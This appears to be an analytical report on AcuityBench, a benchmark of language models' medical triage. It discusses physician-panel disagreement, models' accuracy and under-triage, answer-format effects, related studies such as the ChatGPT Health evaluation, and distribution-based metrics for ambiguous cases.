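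A majority is a looser standard than the 0.75 rule, because a case can meet it even when one physician saw no emergency at all. That probably matters less at the top of the scale, where cases tend to be more clear-cut, than it would in the middle. The 61 HealthBench conversations in the ambiguous subset were split almost evenly between the other two categories, with 31 of the 120 conditional emergencies and 30 of the 110 non-emergencies.

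HealthBench also uses physician agreement to decide what to grade. Most of its criteria were written for a single conversation, but 34 of them, known as consensus criteria, cover behaviour that physicians agreed was important, such as referring an emergency promptly. HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to these criteria, contains 3,671 of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, each with at least one consensus criterion that a good response should meet, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

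Physicians can agree that a model should refer emergencies promptly and still disagree about whether a particular response did so. Borgohain and Mariathas found a 22.5% disagreement rate among physicians applying the 34 HealthBench Consensus criteria to models' responses. The rate was 25.8% on emergency referrals and 30.0% on whether a response sought the context it needed. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses HealthBench Consensus to train a model, overstates the agreement when it describes the criteria as unambiguous and agreed upon across raters.

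AcuityBench's panel-rated consensus subset selects cases on which physicians gave similar answers to the question the model will face, whereas HealthBench Consensus selects criteria that physicians agreed were worth checking. A low score on HealthBench Consensus could therefore still reflect a disputed judgment about the response.

### Other ways to divide the cases

Unanimity is the strictest rule a builder could use. It would make all five vote patterns in the earlier table ambiguous, including the one in which four physicians chose C and one chose D. The remaining labels would be very reliable, but there would be fewer of them, and fewer still with a larger panel.

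Borgohain and Mariathas compare this all-or-nothing measure with two graded ones. One depends on how close the vote was to an even split. The other is the share of pairs of physicians who disagreed:

2 × n₁ × n₂ / (n(n − 1))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of physicians who gave each of two answers, and n is their total. With five physicians, it is 0.4 for a four-to-one vote and 0.6 for a three-to-two vote. These match the averages in AcuityBench for neighbouring levels, because the AcuityBench formula reduces to this one when there are only two answers and they are one step apart. In HealthBench the choice between the three measures made little difference to the results, probably because most items had only two physicians. Two physicians either agree or disagree, so every measure gives 0 or 1.

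A percentage majority is easier to explain than an average distance, and it works with any set of answers. But it doesn't measure how far the dissenters are from the majority. If the builder required four votes out of five, CCCCD and ACCCC would both pass, although in the second, one physician would have kept the person at home. Entropy, which Nie and colleagues used to group their language examples, has the same limitation. It depends only on the share of votes each answer received, so both patterns have an entropy of 0.72 bits.

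A rule can reasonably ignore the distance between answers when they have no natural order, as with a list of skin diseases. There is no obvious distance between eczema and psoriasis, so a benchmark builder who wanted one would have to invent it, perhaps based on how differently doctors treat the two conditions. Urgency does have an order, and a rule that ignores it loses useful information.

The best-developed alternative is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which comes from research on whether patients are getting the right treatment. Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s because clinical trials seldom cover every type of patient a doctor sees. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how a panel, often of nine experts, rates a procedure for a precisely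 described type of patient. The scale runs from 1, where the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms.

A procedure counts as inappropriate if its median rating is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9, provided the panel doesn't disagree too much. Under the usual definition, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The method therefore measures uncertainty and disagreement separately. If all nine experts choose 5, they agree that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. If four choose 1, one chooses 5 and four choose 9, the median is also 5, but most of the experts are confident and contradict each other.

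AcuityBench makes the same distinction. When all five physicians vote C|D, they agree that two levels are acceptable, so the case is a boundary case. When two vote B and three vote D, they disagree, so the case is ambiguous. The RAND/UCLA Method eventually merges these two kinds of case by putting any procedure rated with disagreement in the uncertain category, whatever its median. That is reasonable for advising doctors, who should be cautious in both situations, but a benchmark builder who did the same would no longer know whether to expect a model to accept two answers or to reflect a dispute.

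The two methods also treat a lone dissenter differently. In the RAND/UCLA Method, one or two extreme ratings out of nine can't create disagreement, but in AcuityBench, a single vote two levels away from the other four makes a case ambiguous. This keeps a case out of the consensus subset when the dissenter has noticed something important, but it also lets a physician who misreads a post make a clear case look uncertain.

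The manual shows how much room there is for choice in defining disagreement. Under one of the older definitions, a panel disagreed only if somebody gave a 1 and somebody else gave a 9. Under another, one rating of 1 to 3 and one of 7 to 9 were enough. Fitch and colleagues also present a continuous measure that works for panels of any size and lets researchers move the cut-off. It starts with the interpercentile range (IPR), the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if

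IPR > 2.35 + 1.5 × AI

where AI, the asymmetry index, is the distance between the middle of that range and 5, the centre of the scale. A panel whose ratings lie mostly towards one end therefore needs a wider spread to count as disagreeing.

In one of the manual's examples, the 30th percentile of 12 experts' ratings is 2.3 and the 70th is 6.0. The range between them is 3.7, and its midpoint, 4.15, is 0.85 from the centre of the scale. The range exceeds the threshold of about 3.63, so the panel disagrees under the new measure. It doesn't disagree under the usual definition, because a panel of that size needs four ratings of 7 or more and this one has two. But six of the experts gave ratings of 1 to 3 and the other six gave 6 to 8, so the new measure seems closer to the truth.

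The researchers chose 2.35 and 1.5 because those values best reproduced the usual definition, not because a theory of medical uncertainty called for them. In an early test on 5,566 patient descriptions, the two methods gave different answers on only 96. This is a sensible way to make a new rule consistent with an old one, but it can't show that either rule puts the line in the right place. AcuityBench's cut-off has no earlier definition to match, so it is even more important to know the effect of moving it.

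### Voting again after a disagreement

RAND/UCLA panels also rate cases twice. The experts first rate them at home, then meet for a day or two to discuss the ones they disagreed on and rate everything again. The moderator doesn't press them for consensus. The discussion is meant to show whether a disagreement is about medicine or came from tiredness or a misunderstanding. Sometimes the experts discover they were imagining different patients, and they can then rewrite the case description or split it in two.

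The American College of Radiology uses a similar process for its advice on medical imaging. According to ACR (2021), if panel members disagree widely in the first round, they hold a conference call to check that the case is clear and that everyone has considered the evidence. They then rate the case again. If they still disagree, the panel records a rating of 5, "may be appropriate".

AcuityBench had no second round of ratings, so any misreadings from the first remain in its ambiguous subset. Having five physicians rate each of the 217 ambiguous cases again would have added 1,085 ratings, about a third of the number the researchers collected. A discussion could have uncovered misreadings, as it may have done in Raghu and colleagues' study, where doctors later agreed on a grade for a disputed retinal photograph. It could also have led junior physicians to defer to senior ones. To avoid this,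 a benchmark builder could have physicians reread the cases and vote again without talking to each other, and keep both sets of votes.

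## Scoring accuracy on the consensus cases

Every consensus case in AcuityBench has a reference label, so researchers can score a model on these cases much as they would mark a multiple-choice test. The score also depends on choices the researchers make, most importantly whether they ask the model for a lettered answer or for advice.

### From five answers to one

Linzmayer and colleagues showed each model a case and asked for one letter from A to D, using much the same definitions they had given the physicians. The models couldn't choose a boundary label. Each model answered each case five times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and the researchers kept the most common answer. They broke ties in favour of the more urgent level, because clinicians usually err on the side of caution. Five answers tie only when they split two, two and one across three levels, so ties are rare for a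 fairly consistent model.

The researchers then used these answers to calculate exact-match accuracy on the 527 clear cases. An answer more urgent than the reference label is *over-triage*, and a less urgent one is *under-triage*. If the label is C and the model answers D, D, C, D and B, its final answer is D and the case counts as over-triage.

This procedure measures what a model usually recommends, but a person who asks once gets one answer. Suppose a model picks the right level 60% of the time and the same wrong level 40% of the time. Its most common answer out of five will be right 68% of the time. If those percentages are reversed, its most common answer will be right 32% of the time. Models therefore look more consistent in the benchmark than they would to their users.

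Exact match also treats all errors alike, so answering A for an emergency lowers a model's score no more than answering C. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which uses the same four levels, numbers them from 1 to 4 and subtracts the reference label from the chatbot's answer. The average difference shows whether answers lean towards more or less urgent care. Opposite errors cancel out in this average, so the study also measures the size of each error regardless of direction. Most errors on AcuityBench were only one level from the reference label, so scoring by distance would probably change the results less there than in a test with many extreme mistakes.

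### The results from April 2026

Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 and 22 April 2026. The last two rows of the table give the scores for choosing the same letter every time, calculated from the number of cases at each level.

| Model | Exact match | Over-triage | Under-triage | Boundary cases: answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 85.3% |
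| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 18.2% | 5.7% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 16.5% | 10.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 87.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 28.8% | 8.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% | 85.3% |
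| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 82.9% |
| *Always D* | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0% | 53.5% |
| *Always C* | 14.8% | 35.5% | 49.7% | 81.8% |

With 527 cases, the top score of 85.3% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 6 points is probably real. The next five models are within about 3 points of each other, and 527 cases are too few to rank them reliably.

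Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini have almost the same accuracy but tend to err in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended too little urgency (under-triage) on about 13 cases and too much (over-triage) on 96, while GPT-5-mini under-triaged 87 and over-triaged 29. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore the better of the two if under-triage is at least as bad as over-triage. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged about 37 cases and over-triaged about 41, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is better than Claude Opus 4.7 only if one case of under-triage is more than about 2.3 times as bad as one of over-triage. Many clinicians would accept that ratio, since under-triage can delay treatment for a serious illness, while over-triage usually wastes time and money.

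Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.3%, less than 4 points above the score for answering D every time. It was wrong on 84.4% of the cases that people could safely monitor at home. It was almost never wrong on the C cases because it answered C so often.

There appear to be no published AcuityBench scores for newer models, and some of the 12 were already old in April (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024). The nearest substitute is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Respiratory physicians graded the written replies. The researchers dropped questions for which their experts couldn't agree on a reference standard, so this study also tests accuracy on settled cases.

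ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, they under-triaged 4 (8%), 8 (16%) and 11 (22%), respectively. The questions, scale and grading all differ from AcuityBench's, so these figures can't show whether performance has improved or declined since April, but they do show that under-triage had not disappeared. Xiao and colleagues also asked every question twice, in separate conversations. The two replies were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.

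### Boundary cases

For the 170 boundary cases, Linzmayer and colleagues accepted either of the two levels in the reference label. The models' scores ranged from 74.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 91.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model could score 81.8% on these cases by answering C every time, because C is an accepted answer on 139 of the 170 (91 labelled C|D and 48 labelled B|C). Llama 3.3 70B scored only a point more than that, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored less. The 31 cases labelled A|B are a better test, because C is always wrong on them. GPT-5-mini chose an accepted level on 96.8% of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9% and Llama 3.3 70B on 12.9%.

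A model can also favor the more or less urgent level without being marked wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an accepted answer, it chose the more urgent level 74.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5-mini. Each model showed the same leaning on the clear cases. Benchmark builders should therefore report which of the two accepted levels a model chose. They should also keep boundary scores separate from exact-match accuracy, because accepting two of four levels makes the test much easier.

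### Asking for advice instead of a letter

People don't usually ask a chatbot to answer with a letter, so Linzmayer and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the models simply replied to the person. The written case descriptions contain no question, so the researchers added one asking how urgent the situation was. Another model, GPT-4.1, then assigned each reply a level based on its main recommendation.

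Over-triage fell for all 12 models, from an average of about 18% of clear cases to 5%, and under-triage rose for all 12, from an average of about 12% to 24%. When a model's letter and its advice disagreed, the advice was less urgent 91% of the time. In replies to emergencies, models often began with a less urgent suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and mentioned the emergency department only later, as something to do if certain symptoms appeared.

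The softer tone raised accuracy on cases at levels A and B, where the models' letter answers had often been too urgent, and lowered it at levels C and D. It also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 85.3% to about 72%, which put it sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 70.8% to 78.0% and came first. A buyer who chose a model for a patient-facing service based on its letter answers could easily pick the wrong one.

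GPT-4.1 may have mislabelled the urgency of some replies. To check, two of the researchers labelled 132 replies without seeing its labels. It agreed with one of them 74.8% of the time and with the other 83.8%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 73.3% of the time. Its labels were on average no less urgent than theirs, so it probably didn't cause the shift towards under-triage. But all three used the same written instructions, which were to label each reply by its main recommendation. A patient might read "see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" differently.

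### The ChatGPT Health study

Researchers had already argued about this problem in an earlier test. AcuityBench took its four levels, and the 78 guideline-based cases whose labels it kept, from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026). They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of its launch.

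The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians on the research team labelled these 60 vignettes using guidelines that one of them had compiled. They called a vignette "clear" if one level was right and "edge" if two neighbouring levels were reasonable, and ended up with 30 of each. Their agreement was very high (kappa of 0.90), but some of it probably came from using the same guidelines, so it may overstate how far physicians in general would agree.

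Ramaswamy and colleagues then produced 16 variants of every vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark from friends or family that played down or exaggerated the problem, and adding an obstacle to getting care. That made 960 prompts, each requiring a single letter. On the clear vignettes, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends:

| Reference label | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
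|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: within one or two days | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In the result that drew attention, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within one or two days.

Those 64 responses came from four vignettes covering two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign in the patient's carbon dioxide level but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the diabetes scenario, all five errors came from the version with laboratory results, where some replies described normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. In the version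 without those results, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 16 times.

Later that month, the researchers tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets of emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the service misses emergencies in general, because six scenarios can't represent the range of emergencies people bring to a chatbot. Repeating each vignette 16 times with small changes mostly measures how consistently the model handles the same patient, so it doesn't solve this problem.

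On the edge vignettes, 96.0% of responses were acceptable. This figure has the same weakness as AcuityBench's boundary scores. The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* list 24 of the 30 edge vignettes as C or D and four as B or C, so answering C every time would have scored 93%. When C and D were both acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose C 72.7% of the time.

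The edge vignettes also show that this way of scoring can miss changes in the model's advice. Remarks from friends or family raised the share of responses that departed from the model's usual recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 responses that shifted after such a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable pair, so the shifts had little effect on the accuracy score.

### Did the answer format cause the failures?

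In March 2026, another group argued that the failures came from forcing the models to choose a letter, not from a lack of ability. In their first experiment, which used 17 scenarios, five models scored 6.4 points higher on messages written as a patient might write them than on exam-style prompts. Three of the models recommended the emergency department in their own words but chose the matching letter no more than 24% of the time. However, the patient-style messages also left out other instructions and some of the measurements, so the answer format wasn't the only difference.

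The group then ran a better test, which appears in the October revision by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original 60 vignettes to six models, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
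|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, the models did worse in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledged that the new results didn't support their earlier claim in its general form and changed the paper's title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability". As in AcuityBench, advice scored as less urgent when given in prose than when given as a letter.

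They also read the free-text replies that had counted as under-triage. With patient-style wording, every one of them had been scored C. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, a typical reply recognised the likely diagnosis and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. This advice is more urgent than "within one or two days" but less direct than "go to the emergency department now". The four-level scale has no level between those two, so the models judging the replies had to choose one of them. Some of the under-triage in AcuityBench's conversational test is probably of this kind too.

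About 60% of all the free-text replies made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A benchmark that stops after one reply can't show what the model would have recommended once the patient answered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

Their experiment doesn't rule out under-triage by ChatGPT Health, because they tested other models through developers' interfaces, not the consumer service. Each format also produced a new reply, so the rise from 21% to 50% could reflect less urgent advice as well as stricter scoring. For a closer comparison with their 16.7%, they cite ChatGPT Health's answers to the version of each vignette without added remarks or obstacles. It under-triaged one of the four.

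The asthma patient described only by symptoms remains a problem in every format. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and never in patient-style free text. Ramaswamy and colleagues would call this a dangerous blind spot, but the physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If other physicians agree, the vignette should have been classed as an edge case. AcuityBench doesn't show whether they do, because its panels never voted on these vignettes.

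Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they had already answered similar criticisms before publication. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and noted that only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies. The researchers kept the lettered answer choices because they are easy to score consistently, but acknowledged that a forced choice might hide hedging in the model's advice. They added the textbook emergencies to address the small number. They also argued that real messages are less complete than their vignettes, so real error rates would probably be at least as high.

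The October results partly support that last argument. With free-text answers, accuracy was 84.7% on vignettes that included measurements and 72.6% on those with symptoms alone, so missing information seems to reduce accuracy. Patient-style wording alone did not reduce it when the models answered with a multiple-choice letter.

### What the mix of cases does to the score

AcuityBench's exact-match accuracy estimates how often a model's usual answer would match the reference label on new cases from the same sources, sorted by the same rule. It doesn't show how often the model would advise patients correctly, because half of the clear cases are emergencies, surely a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about their health.

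Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies (99.2%), but its overall score of 79.3% implies that it was right on only about 158 of the other 265 clear cases (60%). If emergencies made up 5% of the cases and the rest kept their present proportions, its overall score would fall to about 62% without any change in the model.

Linzmayer and colleagues checked this by averaging each model's accuracy across the four levels, so that every level counted equally. All 12 scores fell, but no model moved more than three places in the ranking. Equal weighting removes the advantage of being good only at emergencies, but the result still isn't representative of patients, since real cases don't divide evenly among the four levels.

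They also recalculated the scores after leaving out each of the five sources in turn, which changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, dropped from 53% to about 40% without the HealthBench conversations, three-quarters of which are emergencies. Removing the Reddit posts changed the ranking most, moving GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked first and Llama 3.3 70B last. The benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly reliably, but the order of the middle-ranked models may depend on which dataset contributed the most cases.

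All five sources are public, so the models may have seen some of the cases in training. If they had memorised many of the answers, they should have done especially well on the 45 vignettes from the 2015 symptom-checker study, which have been public the longest. But they averaged 59.6% on the 34 clear cases from that study, the lowest average for any source. This is mild evidence against widespread memorisation, though the sample is small.

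Linzmayer and colleagues also didn't give the test to a separate group of physicians, so Claude Opus 4.7's 85.3% could be above or below what a typical emergency physician would score. Even an excellent physician would fall short of 100%, because some clear cases were decided by only a three-to-two vote.

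## Testing models on the ambiguous cases

AcuityBench has no correct answer for its 217 ambiguous cases, so Linzmayer and colleagues had to test the models differently. They compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the physicians' votes and measured what happened when a model replaced one physician on the panel. They also asked GPT-5.4 to explain what the physicians had disagreed about. Medical schools have an older method, the script concordance test, which gives partial credit for any answer that some experts chose. A model can do well by one of these methods and badly by another, because they define a good answer to a disputed case differently.

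### Two ways to measure distance

The *panel distribution* is the share of the panel's votes that each level received. A vote for a boundary label counts as half a vote for each of its two levels, so votes of B, B|C, C, C|D and D become 30% B, 40% C and 30% D. The model's distribution is the share of its five answers at each level. Linzmayer and colleagues measured the distance between these distributions in two ways.

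Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the panel's, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the four levels, and a level with a share of 0 adds nothing to its sum. JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they don't overlap at all. It ignores the order of the levels.

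Wasserstein-1 distance (W-1) takes the order of the levels into account. It is the average number of levels by which the model's answers would have to move to reproduce the panel's votes. It equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals at A, B and C, counting up from A. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 3 if every physician chooses A and the model always answers D.

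Suppose the physicians vote A, B, C, C and D, and the model answers C all five times. The panel's shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and their averages are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The model's half of the JSD formula is 0.178 and the panel's half is 0.096, for a total of 0.274. For W-1, the panel's running totals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the model's are 0, 0 and 1. The gaps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.80.

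Here is how other sets of answers would score against the same votes:

| Model's five answers | JSD | W-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, C, D | 0 | 0 |
| C, C, C, D, D | 0.166 | 0.80 |
| C, C, C, C, C | 0.274 | 0.80 |
| D, D, D, D, D | 0.423 | 1.40 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 0.423 | 1.60 |

One physician chose A and one chose D, so a model that always answers A has the same JSD as one that always answers D, even though A is further from the rest of the panel's answers. Changing two of the model's answers from C to D lowers the JSD because the model now gives another answer that a physician chose. The change leaves W-1 the same because the model's answers now lean too far towards urgency.

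### How the 12 models scored

The table gives each model's results on the ambiguous cases. The last two columns come from replacing a physician with the model, as explained later in this section.

| Model | JSD | W-1 | Change in alpha | Panel medians changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.245 | 0.816 | +0.069 | 34.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.246 | 0.816 | +0.045 | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.247 | 0.857 | +0.093 | 36.5% |
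| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.252 | 0.957 | +0.081 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.255 | 0.884 | +0.096 | 33.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.257 | 0.854 | +0.047 | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.266 | 0.899 | +0.081 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.269 | 0.918 | +0.039 | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.276 | 0.882 | +0.067 | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.277 | 0.858 | +0.078 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.321 | 0.925 | +0.001 | 36.4% |
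| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.327 | 0.915 | +0.008 | 36.0% |

The models' JSD scores lie between 0.245 and 0.327, and their W-1 scores between 0.816 and 0.957. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that no model closely matches the physicians' uncertainty, and that the models' answers are more concentrated than the physicians' votes. They are probably right that the answers are more concentrated, but the distances exaggerate the mismatch because even a perfect model would not score 0.

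### How much of the distance is chance

Suppose emergency physicians as a whole are evenly split between B and D on a case, and a model matches them perfectly by giving each answer half the time. Five physician votes can't divide evenly, and neither can five model answers, and the two samples will often divide differently. Despite the perfect match, by this report's own calculation, the JSD between the samples would average about 0.063 and W-1 about 0.49.

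The chance distance is larger when opinion covers more levels. If physicians in general were divided as in the worked example, with 20% for A, 20% for B, 40% for C and 20% for D, the same calculation gives these averages for a panel of five and a model asked five times:

| Model's behaviour | Average JSD | Average W-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches physicians' opinion perfectly | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Always answers C | 0.30 | 0.80 |

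On a case like this, the JSD scores of a perfect model and one that always gives the same answer differ by only about 0.11. A score of 0.245 is therefore much better than it looks when compared with an ideal of 0. These figures can't be subtracted from the AcuityBench scores, because nobody knows how physicians in general would divide on each case, and boundary votes make the panel distributions smoother than the calculation assumes. Linzmayer and colleagues warn that five answers per case leave some sampling variability in the distances, but they don't estimate its size.

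A benchmark builder could remove most of the noise in the model's answers by asking it about each case 50 times instead of five, which costs little. The noise in the physicians' answers is harder to reduce. The best baseline would be a second panel of five physicians rating the same cases, because the distance between the two panels would show how large a gap to expect even from a model that matched physicians perfectly. Nie and colleagues had such a baseline for their language examples, with 100 people in each group.

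### Why a weak model can come close

Qwen 2.5 7B has nearly the lowest JSD and ties for the lowest W-1, but it was among the least accurate models on the clear cases. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model on those cases, scores worse on both distances.

A model's answers can vary because the case is hard to judge or because the model is bad at judging cases. Both kinds of variation bring its answers closer to those of a divided panel of physicians. Developers can also increase variation by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. That would bring many models closer to the physicians on disputed cases without making them better at telling which cases are disputed.

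To rule this out, a researcher would need to check that the model's answers vary more on the disputed cases than on the settled ones. Linzmayer and colleagues report the distances only for the disputed cases, so their results can't distinguish a model that recognises a hard case from one that is erratic on all cases. They already have the data for this comparison, since they also asked every model about the settled cases five times.

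The model that agrees most with clinicians can also differ between settled and disputed cases. In *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning*, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched clinicians' pooled answers most often overall (69.1%) and did particularly well where the clinicians agreed. Grok-3 matched them most often on the controversial cases.

### Pooling three models

Linzmayer and colleagues also combined the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave them up to 15 answers per case. The pooled distribution had a JSD of 0.191 and a W-1 of 0.738, closer to the physicians' answers than any single model's. Individually, the three models averaged about 0.265 and 0.905.

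Some improvement was to be expected because, on both measures, an equal mixture of several distributions can't be further from the panel than its members are on average. But the size of the gain shows that the three models often gave different answers to the same case. A hospital that wanted to identify disputed cases might therefore learn more by asking three different models than by asking one model three times.

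The researchers still considered the pooled models far too certain. In 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, more than half of the pooled answers were for the same level, while the physicians' answers had "comparably low entropy" in only 8.3%. These percentages aren't comparable, because more than half of the answers can be the same even when entropy is high. For example, if 15 answers are split into eight for C, three for D, and two each for A and B, C has a majority, but the entropy is 1.72 bits out of a possible 2.

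The physician panels often had majorities too. A case with votes of A, C, C, C and C falls in the ambiguous subset even though 80% of the panel chose the same answer. On 165 of the 217 cases, one label received more votes than any other, though not always more than half. The share of panels with a majority would be the right figure to compare with 91.2%, and it is probably well above 8.3%. Linzmayer and colleagues report neither that share nor the entropy threshold they used. The comparison also favours the physicians because the cases were chosen for disagreement among physicians, not among models.

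The evidence for a difference in direction is better. On average, the pooled answers were 0.32 levels more urgent than the physicians' votes. They were more urgent on 66.4% of cases and less urgent on 28.6%. The shift was 0.71 levels on the synthetic patient messages, 0.35 on the Reddit posts and 0.16 on the HealthBench conversations. Random variation in a handful of answers makes two distributions look further apart, but it doesn't push the average in one direction, so we don't need to subtract a noise floor from this result.

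The shift applies only to lettered answers. On the clear cases, the same models gave less urgent advice when they answered in prose than when they chose a letter, and nobody has reported whether that also happens on the ambiguous cases. A patient with a disputed problem could receive advice that is more or less cautious than the panel's.

### Replacing a physician with a model

In the next test, Linzmayer and colleagues replaced one physician's vote in each ambiguous case with the model's most common answer and recalculated the panel's results. They repeated this for each seat on the panel. The change in Krippendorff's alpha shows whether including the model raised or lowered agreement within the panel. They also counted how often the swap changed the panel's median vote.

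The all-physician panels had an alpha of 0.041. GPT-5-mini raised it by 0.096 and GPT-4.1 by 0.093, while Llama 3.3 70B made almost no difference. The researchers treat a larger increase as better.

If agreement rises when a model replaces a physician, that is poor evidence that the model has captured the panel's disagreement. In the worked example, the votes A, B, C, C and D have an average squared distance of 2.6. If a model that always answers C takes each physician's place in turn, the average falls to 2.04, so the panel looks more united. This happens because the model sometimes replaces a physician at one end of the scale with a vote in the middle. Comparing the spread of the model's answers with the panel's would instead count against a model that always answers C.

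However, a model can't raise alpha much by giving every case the same answer, because that also lowers the disagreement expected by chance, which alpha is measured against. This may explain the results for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which chose C for most of the clear cases regardless of the correct level. A large increase in alpha therefore suggests that a model's answers follow the physicians' general sense of which cases are more urgent. That is useful to know, but it is closer to accuracy than to recognizing uncertainty.

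#### What another physician would have scored

Another physician might also have raised alpha. If nine out of ten emergency physicians would choose C for a case and the tenth would choose A, the case would count as ambiguous if the tenth were on the panel. Replacing that physician with a random colleague would have a 90% chance of making the panel unanimous. Because the benchmark selects cases on which the physicians disagreed, some of their disagreement is due to chance, and a new vote would tend to remove it. The increase of 0.096 could be larger or smaller than the one a new physician would have produced.

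The figures for changed medians have the same problem. Inserting a model changed the median in 31.7% to 38.6% of replacements, but the rate for a physician would depend on how the original votes were spread. With votes of A, B, C, C and D, inserting a physician drawn at random in proportion to those votes would change the median 24% of the time. With votes of A, B|C, C, C|D and D, it would change 48% of the time, since any of several nearby labels could become the new median. With A, C, C, C and C, no single replacement could change it.

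The models' rates could therefore be normal for a member of these panels. The rates also differ little between models. Even a weak model such as Llama 3.3 70B changed the median about as often as GPT-4.1. For every model, the average change was a little under one level when the median moved. Linzmayer and colleagues could have estimated the human rate by recruiting a sixth physician for a sample of the cases.

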